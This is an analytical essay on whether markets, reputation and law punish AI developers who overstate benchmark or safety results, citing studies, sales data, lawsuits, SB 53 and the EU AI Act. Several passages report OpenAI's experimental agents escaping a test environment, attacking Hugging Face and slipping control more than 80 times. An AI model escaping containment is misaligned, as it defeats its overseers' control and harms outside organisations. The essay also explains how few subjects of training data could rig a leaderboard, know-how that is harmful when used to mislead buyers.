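Studies of polluters and British financial firms suggest that companies lose little business when they harm people they don't deal with. The safety disputes appear to fit this pattern. Google, OpenAI and xAI continued to attract users after launching models without safety reports, and Anthropic completed the largest share sale on record a day after prominent scientists called it unsafe.

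But developers exposed for inflating capability scores also rarely suffered a measurable loss. OpenAI seems to have lost nothing over o3's mathematics score, even though the score might have misled its own customers. If the penalties are small for both capability and safety claims, these cases cannot confirm that they are smaller for safety claims.

Most of the safety disputes also lacked proof that a claim was false. The Midas Project and OpenAI disagreed about the meaning of a rule, and the signatories of the November statement disagreed with Anthropic about what a responsible company would do. Customers may punish a proven falsehood about safety even if they ignore an argument among experts. The prediction can be tested properly only if a developer publishes a clear safety claim that turns out to be false and harms outsiders.

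The unauthorised actions of OpenAI's agents most closely resemble pollution, because they affected organisations that had not agreed to be part of a test. Bot Mutiny reported that OpenAI put the cost of reviewing its records at more than $500,000 a day, which would come to over $180 million if the work lasted a year. Like the polluters' clean-up costs, this is a serious expense but not a reputational penalty.

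## Whether buyers, investors and staff act on an exposed claim

Few of the developers in the documented cases suffered a measurable loss, but there are too few cases to tell whether that is typical. Studies of many customers, investors or scientists give a better idea of how people react to inflated claims, although most of these studies are about claims other than evaluation results.

### Researchers who use leaderboards they distrust

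Computer scientists should be hard to fool with an inflated score, since many understand how the tests work. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight of them (five doctoral students, one master's student and two postdoctoral researchers) about how they choose language models. Three worked on natural language processing, two on human–computer interaction, two on systems and privacy, and one in another field. In interviews of 30 to 45 minutes, they looked at example leaderboards and described how they had last picked a model. One researcher then sorted their answers into themes.

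All eight doubted the rankings but still used them as a rough guide for narrowing the choice. Seven knew that developers can tune a model to a fixed benchmark, and one mentioned Llama 4. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues. They trusted colleagues more than independent testers, and independent testers more than developers. Some waited weeks or months before trying a new top-ranked model.

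These people would learn little from an exposed overstatement, because they already assumed that developers exaggerate. An inflated score would probably not win many of them over either, unless it impressed their colleagues. Ignoring a developer they distrusted was harder for the three who worked on natural language processing, who said that peer reviewers expected them to compare their work with the best-ranked models.

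Eight people, most of them students, are too few to represent computer scientists, and none was buying for a large company. Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study, so some of their distrust may have formed during the interview. It is also unclear what "continuing" to use leaderboards means for them.

Branford and Kraft (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Trap* that people keep using benchmarks they know are flawed because nobody has a better alternative. They also argue that the developers with the top scores receive praise, downloads, citations and public trust, but they do not measure these rewards.

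### How organisations choose a model

An organisation that buys a model for its staff has more at stake than a doctoral student and may understand the scores less well. For *From Values to Benchmarks*, Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who work for the City of Amsterdam, including data scientists, managers and policymakers. The interviewees struggled to say what a benchmark score meant for their own projects, and even the technical staff did not know common benchmarks such as MMLU. Yet they said raw scores would make them more inclined to pick the highest-scoring model. An inflated score could easily mislead such a buyer, who would then have trouble following an argument about contamination or harnesses.

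The city responded by testing more than 30 models itself and publishing ratings from one to five. A developer cannot raise its factual accuracy rating by announcing a better score. It could still benefit from having trained on test questions, because the city measures factual accuracy with Dutch translations of two public English benchmarks.

Amsterdam also asked its expert advisers to rate ten criteria for choosing a model. They included cost, safety and openness about training data, but not whether the developer had reported its results honestly. Six of the seven advisers who replied gave inclusion the top mark, meaning that a model should treat all citizens alike. A developer with a record of inflated scores would therefore lose little in this process if its model did well in the city's own tests.

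Companies that build products on other developers' models also need their own tests. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), an interview study of 19 people who build such products, notes that they must judge qualities that depend on the product and are often hard to define. Because such testing protects buyers from false claims, it also gives them less reason to care that a claim was false.

### How quickly customers leave

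Customers who feel misled can punish a developer only if they can switch to another. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to models from nearly every major developer, a software company can switch by changing one line of text. Many companies use several models at once, as Fradkin noted in *Demand for LLMs* (2025), so they may not need to find a new supplier.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked weekly sales of 358 model versions on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. They compared sales with capability, which they estimated from Artificial Analysis' benchmark results. A model one standard deviation more capable than another had about 15 times its share of usage, after allowing for price, developer and several other features.

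Customers also switched models quickly. A model in the top tenth for capability at release lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year, mostly to newer models from other developers. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet brought in more than 80% of the marketplace's paid revenue. Within a month of Anthropic releasing a newer version, the older model's share had fallen by three quarters, although rivals were also launching models at the time. The speed depended on the type of work, with a leading model's share halving in nine weeks among programming customers but not falling at all during the first year among translation customers.

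These customers could punish a dishonest developer within weeks, but nobody knows whether they do. Zhang and colleagues used independent test results, so their estimates show that buyers reward capable models but don't show that buyers believe what developers publish. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence of a correlation between leaderboard rank and commercial adoption, but this could arise simply because good models both rank high and sell well.

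A small penalty would also be hard to detect in sales data. An existing model's share of revenue fell by about 23% on average in the four weeks after a rival released a comparable model, and by about 21% in the few four-week periods with no such release around that time. If exposure drove away another 5% of a developer's customers, an analyst would struggle to distinguish that loss from declines of this size.

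OpenRouter's customers can also switch models more easily than most. The data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts. These companies switch more slowly because they must check that a new model works with their existing systems.

### Investors and empty talk about AI

Investors can sell listed shares in seconds, but most cannot see a developer's unpublished test results. The closest evidence on how investors react comes from AI washing, in which companies exaggerate their work with AI.

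*AI Washing* (Li, 2025) compared what 721 US companies said about AI on their earnings calls between 2016 and 2024 with the proportion of their staff who worked on it. Companies that talked more about their investment in AI did not go on to employ more AI staff, but their shares rose more around their earnings announcements. Over the next 180 trading days, investors penalised the companies whose talk had no matching investment. Funds that specialise in AI also held more shares in companies with the staff to support their claims.

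Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, found a similar pattern among Chinese companies. They had an AI model rate how much companies exaggerated in their investor slides, and combined the ratings with how often their financial reports mentioned AI. They compared the result with patents, AI assets and the pay of technical staff. Shares in the companies that exaggerated most did unusually well for three to six months and unusually badly over the six to twelve months after disclosure.

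Social security funds and the larger mutual funds, which tend to hold shares for a long time, were early to identify the companies that exaggerated, partly by visiting them, and cut their holdings. Analysts then lowered their ratings, and small investors sold too. The companies were thus penalized without anyone having to prove in public that a claim was false. A fund that discovers an inflated claim has good reason to keep quiet until it has sold its shares, since the news would lower their value.

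For the people making the claims, it may matter more that the share price rises first than that it eventually falls. Li found that companies whose managers' wealth depended heavily on the share price were more likely to increase their talk without investing more. A manager who sells shares during the early rise can profit even if the company's long-term owners lose.

Neither study measures the effect of exposing a false evaluation result. A company may talk a lot and hire little without saying anything untrue. Li also left out information and technology companies, so the American results do not cover AI developers. Investors in AI developers may react faster because they know more about AI, or forgive more because they are enthusiastic about it.

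### What happens to scientists after a retraction

Employees know better than outsiders how a developer obtained its scores, and those with rare skills can easily find another job. But when they leave, it is hard to tell whether an exposed claim was the reason. Many people left Meta's AI organisation after Llama 4, but the weak model, the inflated score and the reorganisation all gave them reasons to go.

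Science offers better evidence on careers because a retracted paper has named authors. According to MIT News, *The career effects of scandal*, by Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, compared scientists who had a paper retracted with similar scientists who had not. Citations to the first group's earlier, unretracted papers fell by about 10%. Eminent scientists lost more than others when the retraction was for misconduct, but not when it was for an honest mistake.

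Eminence seems to protect scientists when a team's paper is retracted. *The Reverse Matthew Effect* (Jin, Jones and colleagues, 2018) found that a retraction did little harm to citations of eminent co-authors' earlier work. This need not contradict the finding about misconduct, because readers may lose trust in a famous scientist they know to be guilty but give that scientist the benefit of the doubt when anyone on the team could have been at fault.

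Junior scientists may lose their careers over an exposed claim. Memon, Makovi and AlShebli (2023), in *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers*, found that authors often left scientific publishing after a retraction, particularly those with less experience. Some of them may have left for better-paid work in industry, so leaving publishing is not always a punishment.

If the same happens at AI developers, the penalty could miss the decision-makers. Launch posts often have no named author, so outsiders cannot think less of whoever chose the benchmarks. Managers decide whom to blame, and they may have approved the choice themselves. A senior manager who expects to escape blame has less reason to listen to an engineer who objects for fear of being blamed.

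### What an inflated score could earn

A small penalty can deter a developer if the gain from overstating results is even smaller. Zhang and colleagues' estimates allow a rough calculation of the gain from customers who switch easily. Suppose a new model is earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year four weeks after its launch. By their median estimate, it will earn 0.41 times that amount over its life, or $410 million. A new model that ranks in the top tenth for capability comes out about every five weeks, so if this one leads until the next such release, it will earn a little under $100 million in that time.

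Now suppose that the developer overstates the model's capability by 0.05 standard deviations, about as much as the best models improve in two and a half weeks, and that every buyer believes it. The model's share of the market would eventually rise by

e^(2.74 × 0.05) − 1 ≈ 15%,

where 2.74 is the estimated sensitivity of demand to capability. Buyers take weeks to switch, so the average gain over the model's life would be about 10%, or $41 million. If a critic exposes the claim 12 weeks after launch, buyers also take weeks to leave, and the developer keeps about half the gain.

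Let x be the chance of exposure and L the revenue, in millions of dollars, that the developer loses on later models because customers trust it less. The break-even rule for false accounts then becomes

(1 − x) × 41 + x × (20.5 − L) = 0, or x = 41 / (20.5 + L).

If each later model would also have earned $410 million, the results are:

| Revenue lost after exposure | L | Break-even chance of exposure |
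|---|---|---|
| 2% of the next model's | $8 million | None, because overstating always pays |
| 10% of the next model's | $41 million | 67% |
| 10% of the next three models' | $123 million | 29% |
| 30% of the next three models' | $369 million | 11% |

If exposure costs the developer less than 5% of its next model's revenue, overstating results is profitable even when exposure is certain. A 10% loss of revenue on three models would be three times the gain, close to the ratio Karpoff and colleagues found for false financial accounts. There is no evidence of a loss that large in any documented AI case, but nobody has measured the developers' lost sales.

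The example assumes that every buyer believes the claim. Buyers who run their own tests would respond less, which would reduce the developer's gain from sales. But the example also leaves out investors. For a company worth $1 trillion, a 0.01% rise in the share price would be worth more than twice the gain from sales in the example.

Inflating a score may also take relatively little work. Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many of the 57 subjects in MMLU a developer would have to include in its training data to put its model first among 22. For the typical model, 16 subjects were enough if the leaderboard averaged the scores, assuming that the training worked well. About 45 were necessary if the leaderboard ranked models by how often they beat each other.

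### When readers mark everyone down

Readers who cannot tell which developers inflate their scores may discount every developer's scores. This *collective discount* harms honest developers because of what others do. Signs of it appear in other fields. MIT News reports that a retraction reduces citations to other papers in the same subfield by 6%. *The Cost of AI Washing* (Zhang and Damani, 2026) studied cryptocurrency tokens with AI branding after US regulators had taken action over AI claims in traditional finance. These tokens fell further than similar ones without the branding, although the regulators had acted against other firms.

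To see how this affects deterrence, suppose that every developer's model truly scores 60 and that dishonest developers add five points. Readers know this but cannot tell who is dishonest, so they subtract the average inflation they expect from every score:

| Share of developers readers think inflate | Honest 60 is read as | Inflated 65 is read as | Points lost on exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 65 | 5 |
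| Half | 57.5 | 62.5 | 2.5 |
| All | 55 | 60 | 0 |

As readers grow more suspicious of reported scores, they give honest developers less credit, and being caught overstating does less harm to a developer's reputation. If readers assume that every developer inflates its scores and discount them accordingly, being caught does no harm, and a developer has to inflate its score to be judged correctly.

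In this example, adding five points to a score always raises the reader's estimate by five, because sceptical readers subtract the same amount from every score. Scepticism does reduce the gain from inflating a score if it leads readers to give published scores less weight. A buyer who relies half on the published score and half on private tests will be misled by only 2.5 points. The researchers whom Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed behaved more like this buyer. They used rankings as a weak guide and relied mostly on colleagues and their own trials.

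A smaller gain from overstating may not strengthen deterrence, because the penalty may shrink too. In the sales example, the developer would lose $41 million if exposed and break even at a 67% chance of exposure. If scepticism halves the gain but leaves the loss unchanged, the break-even chance falls to 40%, so reputation deters more. If it halves both, the chance stays at 67%. If it halves the gain but cuts the loss by three quarters, the chance rises to 100%, so reputation deters less. Even then, each overstatement misleads buyers less than before.

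There is a little evidence that repeated scandals have less effect. Zhang and Damani found that the fall in AI token prices after regulatory actions had weakened by the third action, and they attribute this to investors learning quickly. Investors may have learned that the actions posed little threat to the tokens, or they may have already lowered their valuations of the tokens. In the second case, a developer exposed after several others would probably suffer less than the first.

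Readers also differ in how much they discount developers' claims. Amsterdam's staff said they would lean towards the highest score, while the computer scientists distrusted developers' claims from the start. Most of the customers a developer gains by exaggerating may therefore be people who take scores at face value and seldom hear about corrections. The specialists who do hear about corrections may have already expected the exaggeration.

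## What the law adds to the reputational penalty

Customers who hear that a developer inflated a score usually hear the developer deny it too, and few can tell who is right. A court has a better chance of finding out, because it can make the developer hand over unpublished results and can question its staff under oath. It can then rule that the claim was false and order the developer to pay, even if no customer has left.

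A court ruling strengthens the reputational penalty, because people who dismissed an allegation may believe a judge. This helps most when the claim misled customers or investors, who can act on what they learn. When a false claim endangers other people, the studies of polluters suggest that customers may do nothing. In that case, a fine has to replace the reputational penalty.

Most cases settle, though, and a company that settles rarely admits anything. Iacobucci (2014), in *On the Interaction between Legal and Reputational Sanctions*, notes that a defendant who pleads no contest pays a financial penalty but loses less reputation, because observers still can't be sure what happened. A declaratory judgment, by contrast, establishes what the defendant did but imposes no payment.

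### How a fine changes what misconduct reveals

Iacobucci's main argument is that raising the fine for misconduct can increase or reduce the reputational penalty. Observers judge a firm partly by what it risked. A firm that breaks a rule despite a ruinous fine must be unusually willing to break rules, so observers learn more about the firm from its misconduct. But a ruinous fine also makes unscrupulous firms behave, so observers learn less from good conduct.

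In the model, a firm obeys the law if

C ≤ pF + R,

where C is the cost of obeying, p the chance of detection, F the fine and R the future profit that the firm would lose because observers think worse of it. R depends on what other firms do.

Suppose that honest reporting costs a careful developer $9 million in lost sales and extra checking, and costs a careless one $14 million. A developer that customers know to be careful will later earn $20 million, one they know to be careless will earn $12 million, and one they cannot place will earn $15 million. The expected fine is the fine multiplied by the chance of detection. These invented figures give three outcomes:

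| Expected fine | Who reports honestly | Reputational loss from overstating | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | Neither | At most $5 million | At most $5 million |
| $5 million | Only the careful developer | $8 million | $13 million |
| $12 million | Both | At most $3 million | At most $15 million |

Without a fine, both developers overstate. The careful one could stand out by being honest, but that would cost it $9 million and earn it only $5 million. A moderate fine makes honesty worthwhile for the careful developer alone, so customers can tell the two apart and the reputational loss grows. The law and reputation then reinforce each other. With the largest fine, both developers are honest, so customers again cannot tell them apart, and the fine replaces most of the deterrence that reputation provided before.

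How a fine changes the reputational loss depends on the mix of firms. Iacobucci finds that if firms' costs followed a bell curve, raising the fine would first shrink the reputational loss and later enlarge it. Lawmakers therefore can't just estimate the reputational loss and subtract it from the fine, because changing the fine changes the loss.

The top row looks a little like the current market for AI models, where many readers assume that every developer picks its best results to report. If the resemblance is real, a modest fine could do more good than its size suggests because it would give careful developers a way to distinguish themselves.

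It would also matter how often the authorities catch anyone. Suppose that half of all developers are careful, only careless ones overstate, and customers learn of an overstatement only when a regulator punishes it. The chance that an unpunished developer is careful is then

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − p)).

Suppose half of developers overstate their results. If regulators catch and punish 10% of those developers, an unpunished developer has a 53% chance of having reported its results accurately, which is barely better than a guess. If regulators catch 60%, the chance is 71%. A $50 million fine at the lower rate and an $8.3 million fine at the higher rate both produce an expected fine of about $5 million, but customers learn much about unpunished developers only at the higher rate.

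### The laws that reach evaluation claims

Several of the laws that a developer could break by overstating a result are much older than AI benchmarks.

| Law | What it forbids | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Deceptive commercial claims | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Usually no fine for a first offence, then about $53,000 for each breach of an order | Orders against Workado and IntelliVision |
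| Texas consumer protection law | Deceptive trade practices | State attorney general and consumers | $10,000 per violation in state cases | Settlement with Pieces Technologies |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices | Attorney general and other public prosecutors | $2,500 per violation in civil penalties | Suit against OpenAI, pending |
| US securities law | Materially false or misleading statements to investors | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), prosecutors and investors | No fixed limit on damages in investors' suits | Small firms that exaggerated their use of AI |
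| EU AI Act | Failing to test and document the most capable models, or misleading the regulator | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | No known fine |
| California's SB 53 | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | No known penalty |

The FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive, so it can act against careless overstatements as well as dishonest ones. Its closest case to an inflated benchmark score concerned Workado, a small company that advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, and that the detector worked well only on academic writing.

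The FTC's order forbids Workado from making claims about accuracy without reliable evidence. It also made the company email its customers about the settlement. Critics of a launch chart cannot impose either requirement, and their corrections often reach only specialists.

IntelliVision claimed that its facial recognition software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and no racial or gender bias. The FTC alleged in December 2024 that the company lacked evidence for these claims. A US government laboratory had tested IntelliVision's algorithms, which did not rank among its hundred best performers. The company also said it had trained the software on millions of faces, but it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variations of them. A public ranking by a neutral tester made the accuracy claim much easier to contest.

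Neither company paid a fine. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ended the method the agency had used most often to recover customers' money. The developer in the earlier sales example gained $41 million by overstating a model's capability. If its only punishment were an order like Workado's, it would keep all of that gain unless its customers reacted to the email.

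The FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported. A subpoena does not mean that the agency has found anything wrong. But the agency can use one to obtain unpublished test results, which outsiders would need to prove selective reporting.

### State suits over accuracy and safety

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a system that summarised patients' records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, meaning the system almost never invented something dangerous. The Texas attorney general alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate. In September 2024 Pieces settled without paying a fine and denied wrongdoing. It agreed to explain how it defined and calculated such figures, or to have an independent auditor check them.

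A rate that low is very hard to demonstrate, because showing with 95% confidence that severe errors occur less than once in 100,000 summaries would require checking about 300,000 summaries and finding no severe errors. A buyer would have learned more from asking how many summaries the company had checked than from reading the advertised rate.

On 16 November 2026, California sued a much bigger company, OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public. Four months earlier, OpenAI's experimental agents had escaped from a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had repeatedly assured the public that it tested such models in secure environments and monitored them closely, but that its safeguards were too weak to contain them and that its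 staff missed or ignored signs of escape.

These assurances were about how OpenAI ran its tests rather than what the tests found. If the allegations are true, the assurances were still overstatements, because OpenAI told readers that its work was safer than its own evidence showed. The victims were mostly strangers to OpenAI, so the law probably matters more here than reputation.

According to the complaint, the investigation has already led OpenAI to tell the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. Legal powers can therefore make exposure more likely, but a determined company can delay it.

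*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem every major laboratory had identified. The reply does not answer the charge of misleading people, but it may limit the damage to OpenAI's reputation if customers believe it.

The penalty for each violation is small, but California courts have sometimes counted one violation for every person a company misled. At $2,500 each, 400 violations would come to $1 million. A court might also order OpenAI to change how it tests models, which could cost far more.

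Florida's Attorney General sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that the company falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe and played down its errors. Fortune (2026) reports that the suit also names Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and accuses the company of suppressing internal warnings. Suing an executive addresses a weakness of reputational penalties, which tend to fall on shareholders or junior staff. But the suit also includes allegations about minors and self-harm, which will probably get more attention in court than any claim about accuracy.

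### What a stock-market listing changes

US securities law forbids materially false or misleading statements in connection with the sale of shares, whether or not the company is listed. A statement is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would care about it. Someone who sues under the main anti-fraud rule must also show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly, so an honest mistake in a chart is not enough.

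Omissions are harder to punish than false statements. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an omission violates SEC Rule 10b-5(b) only if it makes something the company did say misleading. An investor would have a weak case against a developer that published only its best four results out of twelve, without comment. The case would be stronger if the developer also said that its model "leads the industry in coding" while hiding five coding results in which it came third.

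The SEC has punished firms for exaggerating about AI, but mainly small ones. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 over claims about how they used AI. Those claims concerned whether the firms had the technology at all, so the cases offer little evidence of how the SEC would treat a disputed benchmark score.

Listing its shares increases a developer's legal risk in two main ways. A company that offers shares to the public must file a registration statement, and buyers can sue over a material falsehood in it without proving that the company knew it was false. Once the shares trade in an active market, investors can sue as a group, and courts will generally presume that they relied on the market price, so they need not have read the launch post that inflated it.

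Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November 2026 share sale. Suppose its registration statement had contained an inflated test result, and exposure had pushed the shares 10% below the offer price. Under the law on false registration statements, buyers who still held their shares could claim up to about $8.1 billion. They could claim nothing under that law while the shares stayed above the offer price, and Anthropic's shares closed 17% above it on the first day. The company could reduce the damages by showing that the shares had fallen for other reasons.

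In most such suits, investors would have to link the fall in the share price to the false claim. That is harder after a three-point error on one of 20 benchmarks than after a fabricated safety report, especially if rivals launched new models in the same week. Securities law therefore seems to deter listed developers strongly from large falsehoods but only weakly from mild, frequent overstatement.

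### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for serious risks and document the results. The European Commission can ask for the documents, and it can fine a developer that fails in these duties or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. It has been able to fine these developers only since 2 August 2026.

Anthropic reported in a securities filing that its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover would be about $2 billion.

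However, much of what a developer tells the Commission never reaches customers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* (2025) contrasts this with California's new law, which makes developers publish their reports. A false statement to a regulator could bring a large fine, but it would do little damage to the developer's reputation unless the Commission announced its findings. The AI Act's duties for these models also have little to do with a coding score in a launch post, where EU rules on misleading advertising would be more relevant.

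### What SB 53 covers

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, comes closest to a law against overstating safety results. It forbids developers of frontier models, defined by the computing power used in training, from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also be truthful about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

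The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for California legislators, the term covers single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property losses. The model must also have contributed in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

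SB 53 does not cover ordinary capability scores. A developer that measured 61% on a coding benchmark and reported 71% would not violate it. A developer could violate it by reporting a false score on a test of hacking ability and using that score to argue that the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack was low.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes at its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, only large developers face the penalty, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers are subject to the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk but not to this fine.

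Legislators had considered harsher versions. According to the Assembly committee, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* traces the law back to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Under that bill, penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train a model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. A developer that spent $1 billion on that computing power could have faced a first penalty of up to $100 million.

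No one appears to have paid a penalty under SB 53 yet, although the Midas Project has more than once accused OpenAI of breaking it. Its February 2026 complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex depended on an ambiguous rule. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a simpler accusation it made in September. OpenAI had published a new Frontier Governance Framework in May, promising to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for four kinds of danger, including loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing their tiers.

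OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project pointed out that this framework includes no assessment of loss of control. Readers can check whether the system cards include the tiers, so the September accusation is easier to judge than the one in February, though a court would still have to decide whether the framework required OpenAI to publish the tiers.

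The title page of the state's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack cites older laws, not SB 53. Pho (2026) explains in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack. The law requires developers to report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, but this one damaged computer systems. The state might still have used SB 53's ban on false statements, since the law lists escaping control as a danger, though it would have had to connect OpenAI's assurances to a risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. Under the Unfair Competition Law, it only has to show that the assurances were likely to deceive people.

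In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, after lobbying against the original bill. It wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Such monitoring would create records that could contradict a false safety claim. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that the extra costs might also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors.

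The bigger gap may be in verifying what developers disclose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the idea behind SB 53 as letting developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. It concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Without audits, the state depends heavily on incidents and insiders to reveal overstated results. SB 53 protects employees who assess the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general, and these employees are the most likely to know when a published conclusion goes beyond the evidence.

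### Does liability make developers publish less?

Critics of SB 53 object that its ban on misleading statements encourages silence. An honest researcher might be wrong about a model's dangers, or might say something true that officials find hard to believe, so a cautious lawyer would advise publishing nothing.

The strength of this objection depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that a court will find something misleading in a careful post about risk. Under SB 53, the expected penalty for one violation would be at most $10,000, which should hardly influence a company with billions in revenue. If the same post could lead to a $1 billion judgment in a shareholders' suit, the expected cost would be $10 million, and the lawyer might well win the argument. SB 53's low cap makes it a weak deterrent, but also makes it unlikely to silence anyone by itself.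 The good-faith exemption gives honest researchers further protection, though the prospect of spending two years proving their good faith may still discourage them.

Developers that publish no capability scores, such as coding results, will lose customers to those that do, so they will probably respond to liability by making vaguer claims instead of saying nothing. Courts tend to dismiss lawsuits over vague boasts because no reasonable buyer relies on them. "Our most capable coding model" is therefore legally safer than a score of 71%, even though the score is more useful to customers and easier for critics to check.

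SB 53 addresses the objection by also requiring large developers to disclose their assessments. Before or when they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report summarizing their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and any involvement by outside evaluators. A model card that contains this information counts. If the law had applied in July 2025 and xAI had been large enough to fall under it, xAI could not lawfully have launched Grok 4 without publishing these summaries.

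The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise defends mandatory transparency, arguing that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws. If all large developers have to report, one that reports a worrying result will also look less unusual than it would if its competitors could stay silent.

SB 53 requires developers to report their assessments but sets no standard for the tests, so a developer can comply with a short summary of a weak assessment. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that legislators dropped requirements to disclose details of testing before passing the final bill. Developers may also redact trade secrets and security information if they describe and justify what they removed. They report to the state in confidence on the risks from models they use only internally.

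Developers worried about penalties also have a reason to write vague frameworks, because a detailed one gives the attorney general more to enforce. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Forlini that it was "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". The law does require developers to explain material changes to their frameworks within 30 days, which at least gives critics a chance to notice when a company weakens its commitments.

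Courts may limit what a state can make developers disclose. xAI has challenged another California law, which requires developers to disclose what is in their training data. A district court refused to block it, and California has asked the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. Training data and risk assessments raise different legal questions, so a victory for xAI would not automatically invalidate SB 53. It could still encourage developers to challenge the duty to publish safety results, and without that duty they could again avoid liability by saying nothing.

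## What makes reputation a stronger check

A law can make a developer publish its test results, but readers still need a way to tell whether the results are right. Most proposed remedies address this by making it more likely that somebody will discover an overstated result, and some also make the discovery easier for customers to believe. Very few would penalize the developer if customers did nothing in response.

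### Outside tests on launch day

A developer can give an independent firm access to a model before launch. The firm runs its own tests with its own harness and publishes the scores on launch day, while customers are still deciding whether to buy. Meta did this with Muse Spark.

The speed of exposure matters most when exposure costs the developer little. In the earlier sales example, a developer kept half of its $41 million gain because exposure took 12 weeks, so losing 2% of the next model's revenue did not deter it. If a tester had contradicted the score on launch day and buyers had believed the tester, the developer would have kept none of the gain. Overstating would then have been profitable only if the chance of exposure was below about five in six.

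OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside groups tested skills such as hacking and working alone for long periods. But outside testers often get limited access, information and time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means.

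The developer also decides who gets early access. A firm that publishes an embarrassing score may have to wait until launch day next time, while its competitors have their results ready. The early version may also differ from the one customers get, as happened with OpenAI's o3.

### Questions the model has not seen

An outside tester who uses public questions will reproduce a contaminated score. The owner of a benchmark can prevent this by keeping some questions secret. If a model does much better on the public questions than on the secret ones, it has probably seen the public ones in training.

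This comparison needs a lot of secret questions. For FrontierMath, Epoch AI held back 50 problems and let OpenAI see the solutions to 250. If a model could really solve 25% of each set, the difference between its two scores would have a standard error of

√(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/50 + 1/250)) ≈ 0.067, or 6.7 percentage points.

The model's score on the 250 problems would therefore have to be about 13 points higher before chance became an unlikely explanation.

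Another option is to keep adding new questions. LiveCodeBench collects programming problems with their publication dates, so a tester can use only those that appeared after a model's training data ended. Its creators found that one DeepSeek model did much worse on problems published after its release. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites similar evidence from older programming tests, with a gap of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the questions most like their training data and on those least like it. Part of that gap may exist because common questions are also easier.

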